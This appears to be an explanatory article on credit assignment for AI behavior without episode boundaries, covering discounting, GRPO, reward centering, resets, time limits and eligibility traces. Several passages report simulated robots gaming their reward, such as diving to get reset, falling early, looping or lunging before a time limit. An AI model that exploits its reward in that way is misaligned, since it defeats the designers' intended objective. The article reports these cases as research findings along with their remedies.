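# Assigning credit to AI behavior that has no episode or turn boundaries

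## Rewards, episodes and the boundary problem

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each of a system's earlier actions contributed to a later outcome or judgment. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives numerical feedback and adjusts its behavior. Marvin Minsky raised the problem in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collects half a dozen later restatements, all of them about which decisions mattered, given how things turned out.

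Most standard methods of credit assignment assume that behavior comes in units. A chess game runs from the first move to the last, and a chatbot's reply runs from the end of the prompt to an end marker. Someone scores the unit, and an algorithm divides the score among the actions inside it. But a voice assistant that listens while it talks, or a software agent that runs for weeks, produces a behavior stream, a continuing sequence of observations and actions with no given division into units. To train or check such a system, a designer has to choose where to cut the stream, and that choice can change what the system learns.

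### The basic vocabulary

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the usual framework. An agent (the learner) interacts with an environment (everything else) over a series of time steps. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward, a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability that it picks each action in each state. Training aims to maximize the expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, rather than just the next reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1.

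One of the chapter's exercises works well as an illustration. The discount factor is 0.5, and five rewards arrive in order: −1, 2, 6, 3, 2. Then the episode is over. It is easiest to work backward, because each return is the next reward plus γ times the return that follows:

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ · G(t+1)

Just before the last reward, the return is 2. One step earlier it is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, then 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, then 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, and at the start −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2. The first action earned an immediate reward of −1 but has a positive return because of the rewards that came later. The return alone does not show whether the action caused those later rewards.

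A return describes a single run, while the value of a state is the average return from that state over everything the policy and the environment might do next. Suppose the agent chooses equally often between two actions in the starting state, and action a leads to an average return of 2 and action b to an average return of 0. The state's value is then 1. An action's advantage is its average return minus the state's value, so a has an advantage of +1 and b has an advantage of −1.

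Value estimates also allow a shortcut called bootstrapping, which uses an estimate in place of rewards that haven't been observed yet. If recording stops after the third reward, but the agent estimates that the state it has reached is worth 4, it can still compute 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 for the step before. The risk is that an error in the estimate carries into the result. With a bad estimate of 10, the same calculation gives 11.

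### What an episode boundary does

An episode is a stretch of behavior with a start and an end, and training passes no credit across either. Zehnder (2026) writes seven common estimators as one recurrence in *rl-triton*, a library of fast routines for these calculations. The result at each step is a local term plus a coefficient times the result at the neighboring step. At the end of an episode, the code sets the coefficient to zero, so no credit crosses the boundary. If a designer marks an ending after the third reward in the example, the return at the start falls from 2 to 1.5. The rewards of 3 and 2 still arrive, but actions before the boundary get no credit for them.

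An episode can end by termination or truncation. At a termination, no more reward can be earned, so the algorithm sets the value of what follows to zero. At a truncation, someone has stopped an activity that could have continued, so the algorithm adds an estimate of the continuation's value. If that estimate is an accurate 4, truncation after the third reward brings the starting return back up to 2. Zehnder distinguishes both kinds of ending from the edge of a recorded batch, which may fall in the middle of an episode because the memory buffer was full. That edge is not an episode boundary, and the algorithm uses a value estimate for the missing remainder.

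*Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on a standard software interface for reinforcement learning environments, illustrates the distinction between termination and truncation with car racing. If the episode terminates after a set number of laps, the agent should optimize for exactly that number and has no reason to save its tires for later laps. If the episode is truncated instead, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race were continuing. The recorded laps could be identical in both cases, with only the flag on the last step differing.

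Cutting off credit at the end of an episode is reasonable when the next episode begins independently of how the previous one ended, as in the textbook's definition. This holds for chess games but not for consecutive minutes of a conversation, since a user whom the assistant annoyed in minute three may well still be annoyed in minute four.

The textbook calls a task with no natural end a continuing task. The sum of rewards in such a task can be infinite, which is one reason to discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. Another remedy is to maximize the average reward per step. Some tasks can be treated as either episodic or continuing. In the chapter's pole-balancing example, a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. A designer can end an episode whenever the pole falls and give a reward of +1 for every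 step before that, or can treat balancing as one continuing task with discounting and a reward of −1 at each fall. Either way, the return is highest when the pole stays up as long as possible, so in this example the choice to use episode boundaries is a matter of convenience.

### From a score to a changed policy

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. For each action the agent took, the algorithm computes which small change to the network's parameters would make that action more probable in that state, and multiplies the change by the action's advantage:

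change in parameters ∝ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of action a in state s. A positive advantage raises that probability and a negative one lowers it. Because the probabilities sum to one, lowering one raises others, so penalizing silence in an agent that can only speak or stay silent makes it more likely to speak. The true advantage is unknown, and much of the field's effort goes into estimating it. The oldest approach, REINFORCE, uses the observed return. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this estimate is right on average but very noisy when every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same return whatever it contributed.

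Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores a group of outputs for the same question and calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced it to avoid training a separate value network, which is typically about as large as the language model itself. If three of four answers are correct (reward 1) and one is wrong (reward 0), the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. If all four had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. In the basic version, every token gets the advantage of the whole output, so a false start in the middle of a correct proof gets the same +0.58 as the step that solved the problem. *FIPO* (2026) contrasts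 this uniform credit with PPO, an older algorithm whose value network yields a distinct signal for each token.

The method is crude, but it works on short problems with clear answers. With 64 sampled outputs per question, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer variant that scores each reasoning step and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores of the steps ending at or after it. Both versions need a common starting point and a place to stop. A common starting point is easy to arrange for text, because anyone can feed the same prompt in again, but nobody can rewind a live conversation with a real person.

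Often there is no numerical score to begin with, only somebody's judgment that one piece of behavior was better than another. The Bradley-Terry model, a general model of paired comparisons, turns such judgments into numbers. It gives each item a hidden score S and sets the probability that A beats B to

P(A over B) = exp(S_A) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B))

Only the difference between the scores matters, much as a difference in Elo points predicts the result of a chess game. Christiano and colleagues applied this to behavior in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People watched two short clips and said which they preferred. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards that a learned reward model predicted for its steps. If the sums are 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person picks the clip with the higher sum. Training then adjusts the reward model to make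 people's actual choices more probable, using the cross-entropy loss written out in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025). This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so here it is 0.31 if the person picks the clip with the higher sum and 1.31 if not. The trained reward model can score new behavior, and a policy gradient method can use those scores to train the policy. But the label constrains only the sum over each clip, so a single comparison fits equally well whether the model assigns the whole 2 to one step or spreads it over all of them.

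### A voice assistant that answers too late

Some speech models don't use turns. *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, describes one of them, Moshi, as processing the user's audio and its own at the same time without explicitly modeling whose turn it is to speak. A voice assistant of this kind might run in 80-millisecond time steps, or frames. In each frame, it would take in the user's audio and either speak or stay silent.

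The user finishes asking a question at frame 0. The assistant says nothing for 27 frames, a little over two seconds. At frame 26 the user starts to ask whether it is still there. At frame 28 the assistant starts answering, and it talks over the user until it stops at frame 40. At frame 50, four seconds after the question ended, the user mutters "forget it" in an irritated voice, and a penalty of −1 goes into the record. The problem is to decide which frames to blame for the penalty.

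Frames 41 to 50 are closest to the penalty, but the assistant was silent in them because it had given way to the user, and penalizing them would discourage giving way. Penalizing frames 28 to 40, which contain the overlap, would make speech less likely, perhaps also in moments that call for it, and the problem began with the assistant being slow to speak. Some of the wait before it spoke was surely right, since a person who stops talking may only be drawing breath, and it is unclear at which frame waiting became a mistake. The penalty could also go to frame 28 alone, when the assistant started to speak, but by then the user had been talking for only 160 milliseconds. Giving all 50 frames an equal share, as basic GRPO would, discourages silence in some frames and speech in others equally. Penalizing the wrong frames pushes the timing the wrong way. *HiPLEX* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026),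 which trains models of this type and proposes its own rule for selecting frames, points out that the frames behind a late start differ from those behind a well-timed one.

Whether annoying the user is bad is a question about the choice of reward, which comes before credit assignment. Pignatelli and colleagues separate reward from credit by treating credit as a function that takes a context, an action and a goal, and returns the action's influence on that goal. Starting to speak at frame 28 helped if the goal was a short wait and hurt if the goal was no overlap. Their survey also has a small example in which an agent's first move alone decides whether it wins. Every later move is optimal, because no alternative would have done better, but none affects the outcome. An advantage captures this correctly, as it is zero wherever all the options are equally good.

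Better credit assignment cannot fix a badly chosen objective. The textbook describes a maze robot that earns +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount. Escaping after ten steps gives the same return as escaping after ten thousand, so no method of dividing up that return will teach the robot to hurry. In a behavior stream, reward and credit are harder to separate, because a designer who wants to penalize long pauses directly must first define where a pause begins.

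### The decisions a designer makes

One decision is where to end each episode. If training closes an episode when the assistant falls silent after frame 40, the penalty at frame 50 falls in the next episode, and neither the wait nor the overlap receives any of it. Yang and colleagues describe the convention for language models, in which an episode is one full response, an action is one token, and the discount factor is usually 1. The model still partly determines the episode's length, since the response ends when the model emits the end marker or hits a length limit. A phone call has no comparable endpoint until somebody hangs up.

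The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a time step when steps are fixed intervals of real time, though the textbook notes that they need not be. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty loses half its weight over 69 steps. That is 5.5 seconds with 80-millisecond steps but only 1.4 seconds with 20-millisecond steps, even if nothing else in the training code changes.

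What counts as one action is also a choice. In the textbook's exercise about driving, the actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tires, twitches of the driver's muscles or choices of destination, and the reader has to consider whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one level. The assistant could choose silence afresh in each frame, or commit to a two-second wait as an action chunk, meaning several consecutive actions chosen at once and treated as one decision. Using the chunk removes the need to work out which silent frame was the mistake, but the assistant can no longer change course during the wait.

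If the signal comes from people comparing recordings, someone has to choose where each clip starts and ends. A listener who hears frames 0 to 50 notices the long silence, but one who hears only frames 26 to 50 hears the assistant interrupt for no apparent reason, and may well judge the same behavior differently. Each verdict also needs a credit window, the time steps that receive credit or blame for it, which need not match the clip. A person might have to hear all four seconds to judge fairly, even if the assistant's behavior should change in only a few frames.

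Finally, evaluation and oversight require their own choice of span. The delay is about 2.2 seconds when measured from the end of the question to the assistant's first sound. The fault lasts about one second when measured as simultaneous speech, and a rating of the whole call might not reflect it if the user eventually got an answer. Safety checks on unfinished output require the same choice of span, often with more at stake, because a set of instructions can look harmless halfway through and dangerous by the last line.

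## Objectives for behavior that does not end

The sum of rewards in a continuing task can be infinite. Discounting rewards or averaging them over time makes it possible to compare policies, but the two methods sometimes favor different policies.

### Discounted value and reward rate

The reward rate of a policy π is its average reward per step over an unlimited run:

r(π) = lim (n → ∞) E[R(1) + R(2) + … + R(n)] / n

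Early and late steps count equally toward the reward rate. A single rate doesn't distinguish good states from bad ones, so algorithms pair it with a differential value for each state. This value is the expected sum of future rewards after subtracting the reward rate from each reward. If a state's differential value is 5, starting there yields 5 more total reward in the long run than earning the average rate from the first step. As *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, these methods usually assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. The best achievable rate is then the same wherever the agent starts.

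Under discounting, a policy normally counts as optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, object that this gives only a partial order, because it doesn't rank two policies when each is better in some states. This does no harm when the agent can store a separate choice for every state, since some policy is then best in all of them. But large problems require function approximation, in which a network with a limited number of parameters covers all the states. The network can't represent every policy, and usually none of those it can represent is best in every state.

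An obvious repair is to average the discounted values over states, weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there, d(s). Suppose the agent's starting state follows that distribution. Then its state one step later follows the same distribution, and so does its state at every later step, so the expected reward is always r(π). The discounted sum is r(π) · (1 + γ + γ² + …), which gives

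Σ d(s) · v(s) = r(π) / (1 − γ)

The factor 1 / (1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by average value gives the same order as ranking them by reward rate, whatever the discount factor. For example, policies with reward rates of 1 and 2 have average values of 10 and 20 when γ = 0.9, and 100 and 200 when γ = 0.99.

Even so, ordinary discounted algorithms may not maximize the reward rate. Naik and colleagues give an example with a single choice. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose both routes return to the choice after five steps, so that the reward rates are 0.2 and 0.4. With γ = 0.8, always going left has a value of 1.49 at the moment of choice, and always going right has a value of 1.22. Averaged over the states each policy visits, the values are 1 for left and 2 for right. Q-learning, which estimates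 the value of each action and picks the highest, compares values at the moment of choice, so it keeps going left. It switches to the right only when γ exceeds about 0.84.

They conclude that discounted learning in continuing tasks has no well-defined best policy under function approximation, and that designers should maximize the reward rate instead. Raising γ helps in principle, because above some critical value the policy that is optimal under discounting also maximizes the reward rate. But that value depends on how long actions take to have consequences in the environment, which nobody knows beforehand, and most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

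The argument is about what to optimize, so the algorithm can still use discounting. A designer could also rank all policies by scoring each one from a fixed set of starting states. The paper's objection is that a long-lived agent may never see those states again. This is persuasive for a warehouse controller, but less so for a voice assistant that starts afresh with each call.

Discounting can also make it optimal never to finish. In an example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), a goal is five steps away and the steps cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying put costs 1 per step. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying put forever has a discounted cost of 10 and walking to the goal has a discounted cost of 11.4. Staying put is therefore the better policy under discounting, although without discounting its cost would be infinite.

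### Reward centering

Even when a high discount factor is the right choice, it makes values hard to learn. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, trace the difficulty to a decomposition that goes back to David Blackwell's work in 1962:

v(s) = r(π) / (1 − γ) + differential value of s + error term

The error term shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The first term is the same in every state, so it does not affect which action is better, but it can be far larger than the other terms. With a reward rate of 1, it is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

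In the paper's example, the agent cycles through states A, B and C and earns 3 for moving from A to B and 0 for the other moves, so its average reward is 1 per step. If we start from A and subtract 1 from each reward, the running total goes 2, 1, 0 and then repeats. Its average is 1, which is A's differential value. B's is −1 and C's is 0. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the values of A, B and C are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A network that is off by 2% in one state can therefore rank the states incorrectly, and at γ = 0.999 an error of 0.2% can do the same.

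Reward centering removes the constant by subtracting an estimate of the reward rate from every reward before learning. The simplest estimate is a running average of observed rewards. This works when the policy that collects the data is also the one being evaluated. In a test on a row of seven states, the policy under evaluation had a reward rate of 0.25, but the data came from a policy that went right more often and earned about 0.5, and the running average settled at the wrong figure. A second method therefore updates the estimate with the error in the value prediction:

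δ = R − r̄ + γ · V(next state) − V(state)

Here r̄ is the estimated reward rate and V is the estimated value. At each step the algorithm moves both V(state) and r̄ a little in the direction of δ. In the seven-state test, r̄ came much closer to 0.25.

Naik and colleagues then added centering to Q-learning. In one task, jobs with payoffs of 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrive at a set of servers, and the agent accepts or rejects each one. Without centering, typical learned values rose from 27 at a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 to 268 at 0.99 and 1,434 at 0.999, and performance fell when γ was high. With centering, the values stayed at about 0.5 or below and performance remained steady. Results were similar in tasks where the agent pushed a puck to moving targets or balanced a pendulum. In a game of catching falling fruit, ordinary Q-learning worked at high discount factors until the experimenters subtracted 2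 from every reward. That shift does not change how policies rank in a continuing task, but it hurt the uncentered learner's performance and did not affect the centered learner's.

Subtracting the average reward can ruin an episodic task. If an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, the best policy is the one that reaches it fastest. Subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward zero, so a slow route scores as well as a fast one. Before shifting rewards, a designer therefore has to know whether the task ends.

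Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested these ideas on 15 simulated robot tasks and six Atari games. They ran DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on the robot tasks, and DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning), SAC and PPO on the games. All of these except PPO learn from a stored buffer of past experience. They measured each policy by how far its reward rate exceeded that of random actions. Adding 100 to every reward, which adds 10,000 to every value at γ = 0.99, lowered this margin in 59 of 60 combinations of robot task and algorithm. On Humanoid, a walking task, it left three of the four algorithms worse than random. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the margin on Humanoid by between 42% and 75%, but two algorithms improved by about 700% on Swimmer, a snake-like robot.

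Centering removed the harm from reward offsets and reduced the harm from high discount factors, but performance still declined at high γ in many of these tasks, unlike in the smaller experiments. The average gains from centering range from 8.5% for PPO to 158% for SAC, but a 2,273% gain on Swimmer accounts for almost all of SAC's figure. Without Swimmer, SAC's average gain is about 7%. Centering looks like a low-overhead precaution with occasional large benefits, but the discount factor still needs tuning.

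### Resets

A reset moves the agent or its surroundings back to a starting state. Resets and episode boundaries usually coincide in benchmarks, but Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) point out in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* that either can happen without the other. For example, a designer can stand a fallen robot back up and still let the fall affect the credit for earlier actions.

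To see what resets contribute, Wan and colleagues removed them from five robot tasks and ran each algorithm ten times for 3 million steps. No algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most of its runs on Swimmer, HumanoidStandup (a robot that has to get up off the floor) or a modified four-legged Ant. They then added resets that returned the robot to a starting state with a probability of 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% per step. SAC's margin over random actions rose by 1,384% on Swimmer, 201% on HumanoidStandup and 150% on Ant, while PPO's rose by only 9%, 13% and 34%. These figures use the best of the three reset probabilities, which somewhat overstates the benefit of resets, but SAC's gains are too large to be explained by that alone.

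Resets help partly by getting the agent out of bad states. In HumanoidStandup, a robot trained with DDPG stayed near the floor for long stretches, although it was physically possible to get up. But some of the apparent need for resets comes from poorly represented inputs. In Swimmer, the angle of the front segment had no limit and drifted to −50 radians in one run, so the network kept receiving values it had not received before. Replacing every angle with its equivalent between −π and π left the physics unchanged and improved three algorithms by between 347% and 1,608%, without any resets.

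The next tasks kept automatic resets after falls, subtracted 10 points for each one and let credit pass across resets. Wan and colleagues compared the resulting policies with ones trained to maximize reward only up to the reset. On Humanoid, SAC earned 8.01 per step with continuing training and 6.16 with episodic training, but the continuing policy also fell far more often, with 164 resets per 10,000 steps compared with 1.4. In most of the other comparisons, continuing training also gave a higher reward rate and more resets. An episodic learner loses all future reward when it falls, while a continuing learner loses 10 points and resumes upright.

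Farrahi and Mahmood found an extreme case in Hopper, a one-legged robot whose reward is mostly 1 per step plus its forward speed. In the continuing version, SAC learned to dive forward, fall, get reset and dive again, because diving is faster than hopping. When they removed the constant reward and subtracted 500 from the reward for each fall, the robot hopped as well as it did under episodic training. The original task didn't need this explicit penalty because the episode boundary already penalized falling, so anyone who removes the boundary has to add the penalty to the reward.

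The right penalty depends partly on the practical burden of a reset, such as the time someone spends picking up the robot. But the penalty also affects learning. When Wan and colleagues raised it from 1 to 100, SAC's resets on Humanoid fell from 215 to 2 per 10,000 steps, while its reward rate, excluding the penalty, stayed at 7.6. TD3's rate on the same task rose from 6.2 to 7.8. On Ant, though, the higher penalty reduced SAC's rate from 7.6 to 6.7.

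The agent could also decide when to reset, through a reset probability added to its actions. This should allow better policies, since the agent can skip unnecessary resets, and PPO did improve on Ant and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. All four algorithms did considerably worse on Humanoid, where the agent had to learn which falls it could not recover from. DDPG's final policy there scored below random actions in the version with automatic resets.

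### Time limits and unstated rewards

Many training runs stop after a fixed number of steps only to give the agent varied experience. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an algorithm distorts its value estimates when it treats such a truncation as a termination. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and could go on forever, with γ = 0.99. Every state it passes through is worth 100. If the algorithm assumes that nothing follows the time limit, the same state appears to be worth 95 with 300 steps left and 9.6 with ten steps left. A robot that cannot observe the clock cannot tell these situations apart, so its estimate settles somewhere between the conflicting values.

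How training treats a time limit can change which goal an agent pursues. In a small grid with a three-step limit, one corner gave a reward of 50, the opposite corner gave 20, and each move carried a penalty of 1. An agent trained to treat the limit as a termination, and without a clock, always headed for the nearest goal, even with too little time to reach it. A second agent, which could observe the remaining time, stayed still when it had too little time. A third, trained with a value estimate added at the limit, headed for the 50-point corner, which is the best policy if time is unlimited. With the same correction, the simulated robot Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps and could then hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

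If the task really does end at a time limit, Pardo and colleagues recommend including the remaining time in the agent's input. In their example, an agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and -1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump on the last step, because the episode ends before any penalty arrives. Hopper agents that could observe the remaining time similarly learned to throw themselves forward just before it ran out to gain distance. This behavior suits a task that ends there but not a robot that has to keep working, because training doesn't penalize harm that occurs after the time limit.

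A true termination can also bias learning, because the zero that follows it acts as a reward. Whether the agent learns to prefer that zero depends on the rewards it would get by continuing. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied this in adversarial imitation learning, where the agent earns reward for fooling a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the agent's behavior from an expert's.

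Some versions of the method give only negative rewards, and others give mostly negative rewards early in training, when the agent is easy to tell from the expert. Suppose a walking robot gets −0.5 per step while it staggers and −2 on the step when it falls, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, staggering forever is worth −0.5 / 0.01 = −50, while falling at once is worth −2. The robot learns to fall, even though each staggering step scores better than the fall, because steps after the episode ends count as zero. This gives falling an unintended advantage of 48 over staggering forever.

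Rewards that are always positive have the opposite effect, because an agent can earn more by looping than by finishing. In the paper's example, the expert walks from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A fully trained discriminator gives the first step a reward of about 0.30 and the second about 0.48, so the expert's route earns 0.77 at γ = 0.99. An agent that steps back from state 2 to state 1 gets nothing for that move, but it collects the first reward again and earns 1.06 in total.

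This bias can look like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with one that gave the same positive reward whatever the agent did. On Hopper, the agent still reached a return of about 1,000, a third of the expert's score, without using any demonstrations. According to Farrahi and Mahmood, standing still in Hopper also earns about 1,000, so the agent may have learned little more than not to fall.

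The proposed remedy is to treat the aftermath of an episode as a state with its own learned reward. If the expert never falls, the discriminator can distinguish the state after a fall from the expert's behavior. If it assigns that state a reward of −2 per step, falling at once is worth −2 / 0.01 = −200, so staggering, at −50, is better. When a robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible, an agent with always-positive rewards failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly.

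### Robots that learn without resets

A simulator can reset a scene automatically, but with a real robot somebody has to put the objects back. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) lists earlier ways to avoid this manual work, including a second policy that learns to reset the scene, tasks arranged so that one ends where another can begin, and learned behaviors that undo each other. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how well current robot models learn when resets are rare. They used two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In a simulator, each model had 80 steps to put an object on a receptacle and then moved on to another task in the same scene.

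OpenVLA and SpatialVLA both had a success rate of 65% with a reset before every task. With one reset every four tasks, their rates fell to 37% and 25% respectively, and with one every 32 tasks, to 0% and 2%. Each failure left the scene in a worse state for the next task, and objects eventually ended up out of reach. Every attempt then received zero reward, which left nothing to learn from. The theory of reward rates also stops applying in its usual form at this point, since no policy can bring the objects back and the best achievable rate depends on the current state.

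Much of the loss was avoidable. Returning only the arm to its usual starting position between tasks, which needs no human help, raised SpatialVLA's success by 25 percentage points with a reset every four tasks and by 10 points with one every 32. The model's original training demonstrations typically began from a fixed position, so starting elsewhere hurt its performance. Resetting the scene whenever an object had left the robot's reach, in addition to every 32 tasks, raised success from 14% to 64%. This rule also performed best when each method had the same budget of 1,000 resets. Training the model to tidy up did not help, because tidying was as hard to learn as the original tasks. However, the rule relies on object positions taken directly from the simulator, and a real robot would need to detect out-of-reach objects through its cameras.

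Farrahi and Mahmood found that a robot can get stuck even when it could recover from any state. A simulated two-joint arm had to reach a series of targets. Without a reset every 50 steps, it failed or learned much more slowly in most of ten runs, often getting stuck at a joint limit. Their experiments suggest that the policy sticks to one action for too long because value estimates differ too sharply between states. Normalizing the layers of the value network fixed this in simulation but led to emergency stops on a real arm. Making actions more random whenever the average reward stopped rising worked in both settings, although each method was run only once on the real robot.

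Other projects use resets to determine what a robot practices. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a software agent automates the reset, restoring a real robot's workspace through a series of tool calls, sometimes directly to the start of the hardest phase, such as the moment before inserting a pin. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes starting simulated robots from a wide range of positions and contacts with objects, so that they don't have to discover each one by chance.

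Training with fewer resets can also make a robot more capable, provided it still learns. Wu and colleagues trained models for the same number of steps with a reset either before every task or every four tasks. On new layouts with objects touching or overlapping, SpatialVLA succeeded 64% of the time after training with fewer resets and 55% after training with a reset before every task. When it had to do several tasks in a row from such layouts, the success rates on the second task were 33% and 18%, and by the fourth task the model trained with fewer resets succeeded almost three times as often. OpenVLA showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. With a reset before every task, neither model had trained on the disorder left by its own earlier attempts.

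## Carrying credit back to earlier actions

A robot that works without resets can push a cup out of reach during one task and fail a later task because it can't reach the cup. To learn from the failure, the training algorithm has to carry credit back to the push. The simplest method waits for the episode to end, computes the return from every earlier step and then updates the policy. A behavior stream has no episodes, so the algorithm has to update the policy while the consequences of earlier actions are still arriving.

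### Temporal-difference learning and eligibility traces

Temporal-difference (TD) learning replaces the full return with the next reward plus the estimated value of the next state. After every step, it computes the TD error:

δ = R + γ · V(next state) − V(state)

This is the error used in reward centering, without the average-reward term. A negative δ means the step turned out worse than predicted. The basic algorithm, TD(0), adds α · δ to V(state), where α is a small step size. Each update needs only the next reward and the next state, so the algorithm can run indefinitely.

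TD(0) carries credit back slowly. Suppose all values start at 0, α is 0.1, and the agent repeatedly follows the same path to a penalty of −1. The first pass changes only the last state's value, to −0.1. The second pass lowers the previous state's value to −0.01, and the third lowers the value of the state before that to −0.001. The value of a state 20 steps back doesn't change until the twentieth pass. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues prove in *RUDDER* (2018) that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its estimates can grow exponentially with the delay.

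An eligibility trace speeds this up. It is a decaying record of which parameters contributed to recent predictions, and each new TD error updates all of them at once:

z ← γ · λ · z + ∇V(state)

w ← w + α · δ · z

Here w stands for the parameters of the value network, ∇V(state) measures how strongly each parameter affects the current prediction, and the trace parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. If the agent stores a separate value for each state, the trace is one number per state. It is 1 when the agent visits the state and is multiplied by γλ at every later step. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, that factor is 0.891, so the trace falls to about 0.10 after 20 steps. A single penalty of −1 then lowers the latest state's value by 0.1 and the value of the state 20 steps earlier by 0.01 on the first pass.

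The policy can have its own trace, with ∇ log π(action | state) in place of ∇V(state). An action 20 steps back keeps about 10% of its weight. Setting λ to 0 gives TD(0) again. Setting λ to 1 leaves only the discount, so the same action keeps 82% of its weight, but the update also includes the effects of every chance event in between.

Generalized advantage estimation, a common method for batches of stored data, uses the same factor γλ but works backward from the end of the batch. A trace runs forward, as Zehnder explains, so it needs no record of future steps.

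In the example of the voice assistant that answered too late, a trace puts most of the blame on the wrong frames. Suppose the value estimates are all zero when the penalty arrives at frame 50. With a factor of 0.891, about 69% of the weight falls on frames 41 to 50, after the assistant had given way. A quarter falls on the overlap in frames 28 to 40, and 7% on the first 28 frames, which contain the overlong wait. Better value estimates would help. If users who ask whether the assistant is still there usually end up annoyed, a trained value network's prediction drops at frame 26. That drop is a negative TD error, and the trace carries it back to the frames of waiting just before.

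### Learning from each step once

Eligibility traces date from the early 1980s and worked well with tables and linear models, but rarely with deep networks. Most deep reinforcement learning instead stores past steps in a replay buffer and averages each update over a random batch of them. A streaming algorithm uses each step as it arrives, then discards it. This saves memory and computation, but until recently it usually failed with deep networks. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood, 2024) calls this problem the stream barrier.

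One cause is the size of the updates. Gradients from successive steps can point in different directions, and without a batch to average over, no single step size suits them all. Traces make this worse because they accumulate gradients and can become very large. In simulated robot tasks, a classic streaming algorithm diverged even with a step size of 10⁻¹¹.

Elsayed and colleagues limited overshooting, which occurs when an update corrects an error so strongly that the error changes sign. If the prediction is 5 and the target is 6, for example, an update that moves the prediction to 8 has overshot. Checking for this directly would require extra passes through the network, so their optimizer uses a cautious approximation:

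α ← min(α, 1 / (κ · max(|δ|, 1) · ‖z‖₁))

‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the trace, and κ is a safety factor of 2 or 3. A large error or trace makes the step smaller, so the absolute changes to all the parameters sum to at most 1/κ per update. But an error of 100 usually changes the network no more than an error of 1 does, which could slow learning from rare, severe events. The method also rescales observations and rewards, normalizes the network's layers, and starts with most weights at zero, so that learning about one situation interferes less with others.

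In 2024, the resulting algorithms learned reliably on simulated robots and Atari games with the same settings throughout. The actor-critic version, which trains a policy alongside a value network, needed less experience than PPO on three of four robot tasks. The Q-learning version beat the replay-based DQN in nine Atari games and did worse in six. Removing the new optimizer reduced performance the most, and removing the traces also reduced it. But the Q-learning version resets its trace whenever the agent takes an exploratory action. If one action in ten is exploratory, credit can reach back only about ten steps on average, even when no episode ends.

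These control tasks were episodic, so they show that deep networks can learn without stored data, but not that they can learn without boundaries. One test used an uninterrupted stream of readings, taken from an electricity transformer every 15 minutes for two years. The algorithm learned to predict a discounted sum of future oil temperatures, with a horizon of about 25 hours, and its predictions came to match the true values closely. The algorithm had no actions to choose, so this tested only prediction.

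*Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), sets how much a prediction should change and then calculates the step size that produces that change. Without traces, the target is a fixed fraction of the TD error. With traces, one update changes many recent predictions, so the target applies to their combined change. Dividing by the size of the trace would make updates too small when recent gradients are similar, because it multiplies each update by 1 − λ, making it ten times smaller at λ = 0.9.

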